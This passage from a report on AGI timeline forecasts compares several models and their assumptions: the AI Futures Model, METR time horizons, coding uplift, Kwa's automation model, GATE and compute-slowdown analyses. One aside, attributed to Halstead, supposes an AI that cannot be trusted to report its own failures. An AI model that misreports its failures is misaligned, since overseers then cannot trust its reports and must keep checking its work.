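| Horizon an AC needs | AC arrives if every doubling takes four months | AC arrives if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
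|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |
| 125 working years | Late 2031 | Early 2029 |

If every doubling takes four months, raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 years delays the AC by more than two years. If each doubling is shorter than the last, the delay is only about eight months, because the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months and so meets any requirement. People who disagree widely about the horizon an AC needs can therefore still forecast similar dates, if they all accept that doublings get shorter.

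The curves diverge much further in the full model, where Kwa found in his METR note that this one setting could move the date of an AC from 2028 to 2049. Compute grows more slowly in the model's 2030s, so doublings take longer then, and a forecast that puts many of them in that decade gives a much later date. The size of the delay depends on the other settings. In December 2025, with Kokotajlo's settings, switching to a plain exponential delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. If the recent four-month doubling time continued, the switch delayed it only to 2030.

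Lifland gives two arguments for superexponential growth. He believes AI will eventually beat the best people at coding tasks of any length, and its time horizon will then be infinite, which a plain exponential never becomes. He also argues that longer tasks draw on the same few skills. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate things, but an AI that can carry out a hundred-year project already knows how to plan, notice its mistakes and change course, and would need to learn little more for a 500-year project.

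The argument implies that the curve must bend at some point but not when, and Lifland counts this among the measure's biggest limitations. He set the value by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon were, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve, and then gave a little weight to past data. He also expects AI's success rate to fall off less steeply as tasks get longer before the bend arrives, and this warning sign doesn't seem to have appeared.

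The measurements so far give little support to the idea that doublings of the time horizon get easier as it grows. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This may explain some of the speed-up around 2024, when the best models were in the easy range, but not the fast growth since then. Above thirty minutes, the reanalysis found no sign of doublings getting easier, but METR has few tasks long enough to test the lengths at which Lifland expects this to happen.

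Kwa doubts that anyone can determine the setting this way, because he thinks long time horizons are too poorly defined. He asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the same feedback from a manager, or with less. He also thinks three years, let alone 125, is far more than an AI needs to automate most coding.

### titotal's critique and the later dates

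In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. In the model's superexponential case, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, so an AI that could manage only very short tasks today would become a superhuman coder nearly as soon as one that could work for hours. That is a serious fault in a forecast meant to extrapolate from what AI can do now.

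titotal also noticed that the "exponential" option was not really exponential. The model let AI speed up research in that case too, which bent the curve upward. A parallel method began from the date when AI would max out RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and then added estimated times for the remaining gaps. Here the group had shifted that date by judgement after fitting a curve, without making this clear. And titotal thought the whole apparatus too complicated for the evidence behind it.

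Lifland blamed the unclear explanations on a lack of polish, agreed that the group could plausibly drop RE-Bench, and offered titotal $500 for finding the errors. He admitted that shortening every doubling by 10% was crude and said he would rather have given the curve some chance of bending after each doubling. But he defended giving superexponential growth a substantial chance, and he thought the model should include a best guess for each relevant factor, even if that made it complicated.

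The replacement model in December 2025 put full coding automation in December 2031, about 3 to 5 years later than the old model had. The delay is five years measured from the old model's superexponential version, and a little over three measured from its exponential version, which gave September 2028. Part of the delay came from correcting β in the equation above, which the old model had in effect unintentionally set to zero. The group also projected slower growth in compute and staff, which added about a year.

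The new model kept the superexponential curve. Lifland gave it a 45% chance in the old model and about 90% in the new one. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a test of the new model against past data and pointed out that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year after publication.

### Uplift and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does, and that reasonable disagreement about the curve leads to vastly different dates. They added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an AC needs.

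One method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In August the group put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what revenue a company would have on reaching AC, though they expect revenue to grow only five to seven times a year from now on. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of training new models.

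The other uses coding uplift. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain brings uplift to 2. In the full model, the present uplift and its growth rate determine the S-shaped automation curve, and the forecast date is when the curve reaches full automation of coding.

The forecast gives uplift the most weight. The speed-up an AC would bring is easier to estimate than its time horizon or revenue, and uplift is expected to grow more nearly exponentially, so the dispute over the curve matters less. The disadvantage is that uplift estimates rely heavily on programmers' self-reports, whereas METR can measure time horizons directly.

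Versions of the model based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because all three versions share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about compute. The forecasters also admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards settings that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift calculation before he chose his uplift settings.

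### The uplift calculation

Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the AC's arrival in May 2028.

Suppose all three guesses lean too far towards an early date. If uplift is only 1.5 today, an AC needs an uplift of 32 (the full model's median), and the gain doubles every ten months, then the gain has to grow from 0.5 to 31. That takes just under six doublings, or about 60 months, so the AC arrives in mid-2031. The table shows the effect of changing the guesses one at a time and together, and includes a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value.

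| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift from an AC | Doubling time of the gain | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 5 months | 5.25 | October 2028 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 months | 4.25 | Early 2030 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 10 months | 5.95 | Mid-2031 |

The doubling time affects the date most because it multiplies everything else. Halving the gain in any given month adds only one doubling, so someone who thinks AI barely helps programmers today but accepts the five-month doubling still gets a date around 2030.

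Kokotajlo took his doubling time from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If those figures are accurate, the gain above 1 was doubling about every two months. He lengthened this estimate because the newest model in the comparison was unusually strong for its date, and again because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. The doubling time may still be about right if staff always exaggerate to the same degree, but it would be too short if they exaggerate more as the tools get better.

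An AC would come before AGI. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from AC to superintelligence was a year and a half, and Lifland's was two years, with TED-AI arriving between the two. Adding up to two years to the dates in the table puts AGI between 2028 and 2033. Forecasters who differ modestly on three uncertain numbers can therefore disagree about whether AGI arrives before 2029 or well inside the 2029 to 2034 window.

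### Adjusting the answer by judgement

The forecasters adjust the dates their model gives them. In December 2025, Lifland put his own median for an AC about a year and a half after the model's, mainly because of his experience with the old model. One version of it had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder while his own median was 2030, and he now thinks the later date was closer. He made a smaller correction this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also suspects that good training data will be harder to get than the model assumes, especially where companies can't rely on AI-generated data, since the model has data improving in step with methods. He widened the range too, giving a 10% chance that an AC would arrive after 2085.

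In August Lifland lengthened his dates again for the same two reasons, and his median for an AC was January 2030. Kokotajlo largely accepted the model's output but moved it a month earlier, to a median of November 2027, because events seemed to be running at about three quarters of the speed in *AI 2027*. The two had built the same model, yet their medians were more than two years apart, partly because they used different settings. The AI Futures Project says that, outside the model, the largest difference between them is probably intuition. Recent progress in coding agents feels to Kokotajlo on track for an AC in 2027 or 2028, while to Lifland it feels slower.

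Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident. With his settings, it gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, and he lowered that to 60%. He suspected that something other than technical skill might become the limit. If an AI writes excellent code but misjudges what its users want, or can't be trusted to report its own failures, people will have to keep checking it, and uplift will grow more slowly. He also set a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of the runs, to allow for delays that a simple mathematical model would miss.

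In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's report on Anthropic implied a speed-up of that size. With little time to rebuild the model, they kept only the simulated runs that matched the figure, and the median date for a SAR in those runs was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, to reflect how recently AI had begun to help so much. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave out any further acceleration, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

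Filtering the runs this way keeps the dates consistent with the new evidence, but it relies on the small fraction of runs that the model had treated as improbable, and nobody had chosen their settings for being realistic. The evidence is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important data from their report, saying it could help competitors.

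In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He warns that when growth is accelerating, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

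## What date follows from steady progress without a breakthrough?

In February, METR (2026) published Thomas Kwa's simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has eight settings instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. In Kwa's model, compute and methods keep improving at roughly their present pace, without a sudden leap, and AI does a growing share of AI research. In the median run, that share passes 99% in 2032. (The note gives late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 further down.) Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work, describes most of his settings as educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date.

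### The two equations

The first equation gives the growth of software efficiency, *S*, which is how much ability developers get from each unit of compute:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The constants α and ζ determine how much it helps to add labour and compute, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find, as in the AI Futures Model.

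People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. Kwa assumes AI does its own share so fast that nobody waits for it. Research output rises much less than labour does, because it grows as labour to the power α, which his ranges put between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only 2.5.

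The second equation turns better AI into more automation:

*f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *v* × (ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*)

*C* × *S* is the effective compute of the best AI, and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The constant *v*, the speed of automation, sets how quickly the automated share of tasks rises as effective compute grows. Kwa usually quotes its inverse, 1/*v*. If 1/*v* is 3, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^3, or about 20, to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%.

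The quantity *x* is the log-odds of automation, the natural logarithm of *f*/(1 − *f*). It is 0 when AI can do half the tasks, 1 at 73% and 4.6 at 99%. The curve is S-shaped because Kwa expects that once AI does most of the work, each further improvement will automate a constant fraction of the remaining work.

### Three cautious assumptions

As first published, the METR note listed three assumptions that Kwa had chosen to be cautious, meaning that they push the date later.

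He allowed no superexponential growth and started from methods becoming five times as efficient each year. An edit the next day removed this item from the list. The revised note describes slower-than-exponential growth in efficiency as an incidental result of his settings and of leaving out research taste.

In Kwa's model, automation also approaches 100% without reaching it, so people always have something left to do. In the AI Futures Model, coding automation follows a curve that would level off at 105%, so AI can eventually do all of it.

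Finally, one task cannot substitute for another. If AI can write unlimited code but cannot decide which experiment to run, extra code does nothing to make up for slow decisions. The AI Futures Model, by contrast, allows a little substitution.

One of Kwa's other choices, combining labour and compute with the standard Cobb-Douglas formula from economics, brings the date forward. Under this formula, each doubling of labour raises output by the same percentage however scarce chips become. Lifland objected that unlimited labour would then produce unlimited progress from a fixed stock of chips. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little to affect the result much. A commenter rebuilt the model so that scarce chips could hold researchers back, and found that this delayed the date by perhaps two years.

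### A worked example

A simplified version needs only the second equation. If software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. With 1/*v* = 3, the log-odds of automation then rise by ln(13)/3, or about 0.86, a year. The middle of Kwa's range for January 2026 is 37.5%, which has log-odds of −0.51. Reaching 99%, which has log-odds of 4.60, takes 5.11/0.86 years, or about six, which gives a date around the start of 2032.

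| January | Share of AI research automated | Uplift, 1/(1 − *f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 1.6 |
| 2027 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 2028 | 77% | 4.3 |
| 2029 | 89% | 8.8 |
| 2030 | 95% | 19 |
| 2031 | 98% | 44 |
| 2032 | 99% | 102 |

In Kwa's forecast, the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially and doubles about every ten months. Kokotajlo's August calculation for an Automated Coder extrapolated the same kind of quantity, for coding alone, with a doubling time of five months. The difference in doubling times explains much of the gap between their dates.

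The example leaves out the first equation. In the full model, AI's help speeds up the search for better methods, while β makes them harder to find. Growth in compute and staff also slows around 2030. A rough calculation that includes all of this, with the other settings at the middle of their ranges, puts 99% automation in early 2033, about a year later than the example. Efficiency grows a little over 4-fold a year for most of the 2020s and less than 3-fold a year by 2032. There is no explosion in this version because ideas get harder to find too quickly for AI's help and the growth in compute and staff to compensate.

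Newer evidence suggests that at least one company is ahead of this schedule. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated the uplift from AI using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half a researcher's time and AI has not sped up the other half, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. He lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and researchers may now write code they hardly need. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure from an early METR experiment, the uplift is only about 2. Others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

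In the example, uplift rises from 1.8 in the spring of 2026 to 2.5 early in 2027, so Anthropic was about eight months ahead of that schedule if Kwa's central estimate is right. The lead may be larger, because the July figure measures how much faster each researcher works, and that helps more than multiplying the staff by the same factor.

### Which settings move the date

Kwa varied one setting at a time while drawing the others at random from their ranges. The two that mattered most were β, which he put between 0.3 and 1, and 1/*v*, between 1.5 and 4.2. The division of credit between labour and compute made little difference, because both grow quickly.

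The median reaches 2036 only if 1/*v* is above 3.6, the value at which effective compute must grow 37-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. Raising β to 0.9 delays the median only to 2034. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 requires both 1/*v* and β to be high, but his figures suggest that a high 1/*v* alone could be enough. Such a value is plausible, since his colleague David Rein puts 1/*v* between 2.1 and 4.2, and more than a quarter of that range lies above 3.6.

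The simplified calculation shows why the speed of automation matters so much more than the starting point.

| 1/*v* | 25% automated in January 2026 | 37.5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | April 2029 | End of 2028 | September 2028 |
| 3 | August 2032 | End of 2031 | May 2031 |
| 4.2 | April 2035 | May 2034 | July 2033 |

Nobody has measured 1/*v* well. Kwa checked the implied pace against a guess that AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025. Going from 20% to 37.5% in a year raises the log-odds by 0.88, almost exactly the rate in the example. But both percentages are guesses, and one of the developers of the AI Futures Model doubted that evidence about uplift was good enough to narrow the range of dates. He also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view is less certain than the model's output.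 He wanted to test the model on earlier years, but AI automated too little research before 2025 for that test to be very informative.

### Would only a wall push the date past 2036?

After trying variations on both models, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. METR explains that by a wall he means something like growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, while nobody finds a better architecture and the labs find no new worthwhile uses for their resources. Developers have already found several such uses, and Kwa thinks one or two more could keep progress going.

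His forecast already includes the slowdown in compute and staff, so the exception depends on methods. In the worked example, with compute on Kwa's slowing schedule, AI still reaches 99% by January 2036 if efficiency grows an average of 2.1-fold a year instead of 5-fold. If methods stopped improving, growth in compute alone would bring AI to 99% around 2050.

At these settings, only a severe slowdown would make the forecast fail, and "wall" seems a fair word for that. If 1/*v* is 4.2, however, efficiency has to grow 3.9-fold a year on average to meet the 2036 deadline. A slowdown from 5-fold to 3.5-fold would be enough to miss it, and few people would call that a wall. Whether the claim holds "barring a wall" therefore depends on the value of 1/*v*, which Kwa and Rein can only guess.

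The claim also depends on the shape of the automation curve, which passes 99% if effective compute keeps growing. If known methods can't do some part of research, the curve will flatten below 99% and more compute will not help. The obvious candidate is judgement about questions whose answers no program can check, since models did poorly at this in METR's November tests. Kwa could count that as a wall too, but then the claim would be close to true by definition. The claim is testable only if people could recognise a wall before 2036, for example from several years in which efficiency grows less than 2-fold.

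Even 99% automation would fall short of a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary. Kwa's model treats coding and research taste as one skill and always leaves some tasks to humans. AGI would probably come later still. If 99% automation is roughly what Greenblatt calls parity in AI research, his typical gap of 1.75 years between parity and TED-AI would put AGI in 2034 or a little after.

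### Adding the rest of the economy

Kwa sets the growth of compute in advance, whereas in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, it depends on how much the world invests. Investment pays for chips and research, which produce more capable AI and more copies of it. As AI takes over more of the world's work, output rises, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. Each year, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to give a typical household the best lifetime of consumption.

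As in Kwa's model, the automated share of tasks depends on effective compute, but this model covers the whole economy. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the share stays flat until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises by an equal amount with every tenfold increase until AI can do every task. Epoch AI's default values are about 10^30.5 training operations for the threshold and 10^36.5 for the end point. The end point comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution.

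The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. At Kwa's 13-fold growth, effective compute would reach the end point late in 2034, just under ten years later. GATE also lets an AI attempt harder tasks by using more computation on each one. With the maximum allowance, the same growth would reach the end point by mid-2032.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that AGI arrives in 2034 under GATE's median settings. This is the AI Futures Project's reading of the model. Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs follow from the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The end point alone could lie anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. At 13-fold annual growth, each factor of ten takes about eleven months, so that range covers about seven years.

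Investment in GATE is also far higher than it was in reality. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, a year when the Stargate project's $500 billion was considered enormous. In the default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive to be plausible. Adding doubtful investors, and companies that capture only part of the value of their research, lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure. With less investment, the world would reach the end point later.

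Other omissions make GATE's date too early. Epoch AI assumes that any task can be automated with enough compute, that data never runs short, and that AI needs no robots to do physical work. According to the technical paper, delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. Ten years of 2.6-fold annual growth from the 2025 run would reach nearly 10^30, which is within that range.

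In the other direction, GATE excludes a burst of software progress in which AI improves itself quickly while the economy grows at an ordinary pace. The AI Futures Project considers such a burst a serious possibility. An older model by Tom Davidson gave 2040 when he built it, and an updated version now gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's 2034 therefore only weakly supports Kwa's 2032, particularly because both models derive automation from effective compute and assume that AI can eventually do virtually everything.

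Economists tend to be more doubtful about the effect on growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that still hold back production after others are automated, restrain any growth explosion. GATE includes weak links too, yet Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. Kwa's ban on substitution is a stricter version of the same idea, but it applies only to AI research. He thinks his disagreement with these economists is about whether AI research is much easier to automate than work in general. If it is, a lab could reach 99% automation in 2032 while hospitals, building sites and most offices still depended on people.

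## How much later would AGI come if computing power grew more slowly?

The delay depends mostly on whether methods would keep improving without the extra compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, each doubling would take twice as long, so compute would grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. In the simplified version of Kwa's model, AI research reaches 99% automation around the start of 2032. With compute growth halved, that happens in spring 2033 if methods still become 5 times as efficient each year, and at the end of 2037 if progress in methods halves too.

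Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if compute grew more slowly, methods would also improve more slowly, because researchers have plenty of ideas and are mainly short of chips to test them on.

### Deriving the rule

Whitfill and colleagues start from two trends in the years up to 2025. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months, and the compute that OpenAI used for research and development grew at a steady rate. That compute includes training runs and experiments but not serving customers. The researchers estimated it from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converting dollars into calculations by guessing which chips the company used, how heavily it used them and what they cost.

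They then assume that the time horizon, *Y*, depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of methods, *A*. Efficiency improves according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

where *E* is the compute spent on experiments, λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. Kwa and the AI Futures Project use equations of the same form, but theirs include researchers.

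Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. More experiments raise this rate, and the increasing difficulty of finding improvements lowers it. These effects cancel out when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that while compute grows as fast as it does now, this balance returns within months of a disturbance, so they assume it always holds.

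If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total, then

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and methods stay the same. Horizons and compute both grew steadily until 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

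Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate by Whitfill and Anson Ho puts λ/β at about 0.95. With those values, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if methods don't change, and nearly 8 times as long once ten times as many experiments have improved the methods. So more than half of the benefit of compute, measured in doublings, comes directly from training, and the rest from better methods.

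### Testing it on two families of models

The rule holds only if γ is constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models that differ in size but use the same methods. They used the various sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They had the Llama models tested on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually tests models, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores.

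If γ is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks. The largest models fell below the line, however, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

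Even then the line flattened slightly at the top. Whitfill and colleagues say the result is consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families, both from 2024, and other theories could also explain a constant γ. The best model at the end of 2024 had a horizon of about 40 minutes (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), so the test provides little evidence about horizons of weeks or months.

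The flattening would lengthen the delay caused by slower compute growth. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, their curve fit the data slightly better, and the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. If γ rises instead, their main forecast overstates the delay.

### OpenAI's spending plans

To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending, which run to 2030, and assumed that the price of a given level of chip performance would keep falling at its 2018 to 2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute keeps growing at about its old pace until around 2028, then slows. They assume the slower rate continues after 2030.

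If computing power grows more slowly, an AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033, not in 2029 as the old trend implied. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years. The paper describes this scenario as mainly illustrative, and it depends entirely on one company's plans from 2025.

A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. AI reaches a one-day horizon while compute is still growing fast, so a slowdown in 2028 hardly affects that milestone. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it takes longer to reach one month, and more of its doublings happen at the slower rate. AGI is harder than any of these milestones, so it would be delayed at least as much, unless AI researchers made up for the missing compute.

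### From three hours to a month

In May 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A working month of about 167 hours is 54 times as long, so reaching it would take 5.75 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take about 40 months, until September 2029. If compute growth had halved at once, each doubling would take 14 months, and the horizon would reach a working month after about 80 months, in January 2033.

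The table repeats the calculation for a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, which Kokotajlo now thinks an Automated Coder needs. It also includes a slowdown that starts only in January 2029 and the shorter doubling time of 131 days that METR (2026) found for models since 2023.

| 80% horizon | Doubling time now | Compute growth continues | Growth halves in January 2029 | Growth halves in May 2026 |
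|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7 months | September 2029 | May 2030 | January 2033 |
| One working year | 7 months | October 2031 | July 2034 | March 2037 |
| One working month | 131 days | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| One working year | 131 days | September 2029 | May 2030 | January 2033 |

If AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) doubles every seven months, a slowdown in computing power growth in 2029 delays the one-month horizon by eight months and the one-year horizon by almost three years. AGI would come later than an Automated Coder, so its date would move from the early 2030s to after 2034. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, the slowdown delays the one-year horizon by only eight months, because AI makes most of the progress toward it before the slowdown starts.

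The faster doubling time is also a problem for the theory. If horizons grow in proportion to compute, their growth should have sped up only if compute growth did, or if γ rose. Some of the speed-up may come from companies moving compute into reinforcement learning, a shift they can make only once. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. If this one-time shift explains the speed-up, the seven-month doubling time may be the better guide to the early 2030s. METR had seen no sign of horizons growing more slowly by May 2026, but the compute slowdown in OpenAI's plans was not due for another two years.

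The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 26 months at seven months per doubling. If compute growth halves, the same range corresponds to 52 months.

Starting from performance on real work instead gives a later date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Extrapolating from these rates puts the agents' 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, at a little over two hours. A horizon of one month is about 6.25 doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, agents would reach it in mid-2030, or in early 2034 if compute growth halved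 now.

### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

All these delays depend on the assumption that a shortage of researchers, human or AI, never holds back progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. It also rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster without more chips. They say their model holds only until such a singularity begins.

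An appendix adds researchers to the equation, so that efficiency depends on both experiments and labour. Labour gets a weight of 0.67, which Whitfill and Ho estimated for OpenAI. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continues at that rate while compute growth halves, horizons grow about 45% more slowly, compared with 50% when researchers are left out of the equation. Human hiring therefore makes little difference. If a shortage of money also slowed hiring, the drop would return to about 50%.

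AI could increase research labour much faster than hiring does. The same equation shows how fast the uplift from AI would have to grow to fully offset a halving of compute growth. All the figures below assume that λ/β is 0.95 and that compute was growing 3.3-fold a year before the slowdown, as fast as a time horizon that doubles every seven months.

| Weight of labour in research | Whose estimate | Growth in uplift needed each year |
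|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Whitfill and Ho, for OpenAI | 3.4-fold |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt | 5-fold |
| 0.35 | Kwa, top of his range | 18-fold |

In the worked example from Kwa's model, uplift roughly doubles each year from 2028. At a labour weight of 0.67, that would cancel a little over half of the loss from slower compute growth. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, uplift would grow about threefold in the first year and more than fourfold in the next, which would cancel nearly all of the loss or more than offset it. At Kwa's weights, no uplift that anyone has forecast would be enough to cancel it.

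The table may overstate how much AI help is needed, because the equation counts that help as extra staff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a tenfold uplift is worth far more than ten times as many people, who would have to divide up the work and coordinate. The uplift is more like giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes.

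Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 comes from a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to question how much of Anthropic's recent speed-up is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This would not contradict the proportional rule, which concerns compute for training and experiments combined. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and that counting this growth cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half.

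The calculations in the table use the Cobb-Douglas formula, as Kwa's model does. The AI Futures Model makes it slightly harder for labour to replace compute. According to METR's note, the model's median for this setting is −0.15, where 0 is Cobb-Douglas and negative numbers mean that researchers increasingly run short of chips. If the true value is well below zero, extra AI researchers soon spend their time waiting for experiments, and the original rule of Whitfill and colleagues is close to right.

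If it is above zero, enough automated researchers could eventually make progress with hardly any new chips, perhaps by designing smaller experiments or by working out more of the answer before running them. Slower compute growth would then delay AGI only until AI research became good enough to sustain itself. But automated researchers also run on chips, so a shortage would limit both how many of them a lab could use and how many experiments they could run.

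How long a slowdown would delay AGI therefore depends on when AI takes over AI research. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives before 2029, a slowdown that begins that year will come too late to delay it. Under Kwa's assumptions, AI is still doing only about 89% of the research at the start of 2029, and slower growth would affect all the progress still needed.

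## Can chips, electricity and money keep growing into the early 2030s?

Chips, electricity and money probably can't keep growing at today's pace into the early 2030s. Forecasters disagree mainly about how soon growth will slow and how sharply. The best-known argument that a turning point is close is Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, updated October 2026). The compute available for training and running AI now grows about threefold a year, and Todd argues that neither compute nor the research workforce can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. He calls 2028 to 2032 the "moment of truth", when either AI will be good enough to fund its own growth and do much of its own research, or progress will slow and AGI may come much later.

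On this argument, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is highest while compute and research are growing fastest, and it falls once they slow. Someone who accepts this should think AGI is less likely to arrive in 2034 than in 2030, even if they think it will probably arrive by 2034.

Todd expects the supply of researchers to be the last limit to matter. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. If it kept growing tenfold every four years, it would have 30,000 by 2029 and 300,000 by 2033. Todd thinks AI companies can keep hiring fast enough until the end of the decade but will start to run short of talent in the early 2030s, unless AI can do the work by then.

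### The price of another tenfold increase

The final training run of GPT-4 probably used about $40 million of compute. Todd estimates that by around 2028 a developer could use about a thousand times as much compute for about $6 billion, on a cluster of chips and buildings worth about $60 billion. Dario Amodei puts the cost of a model of that generation at about $10 billion, and Google, Microsoft and Meta can afford either amount.

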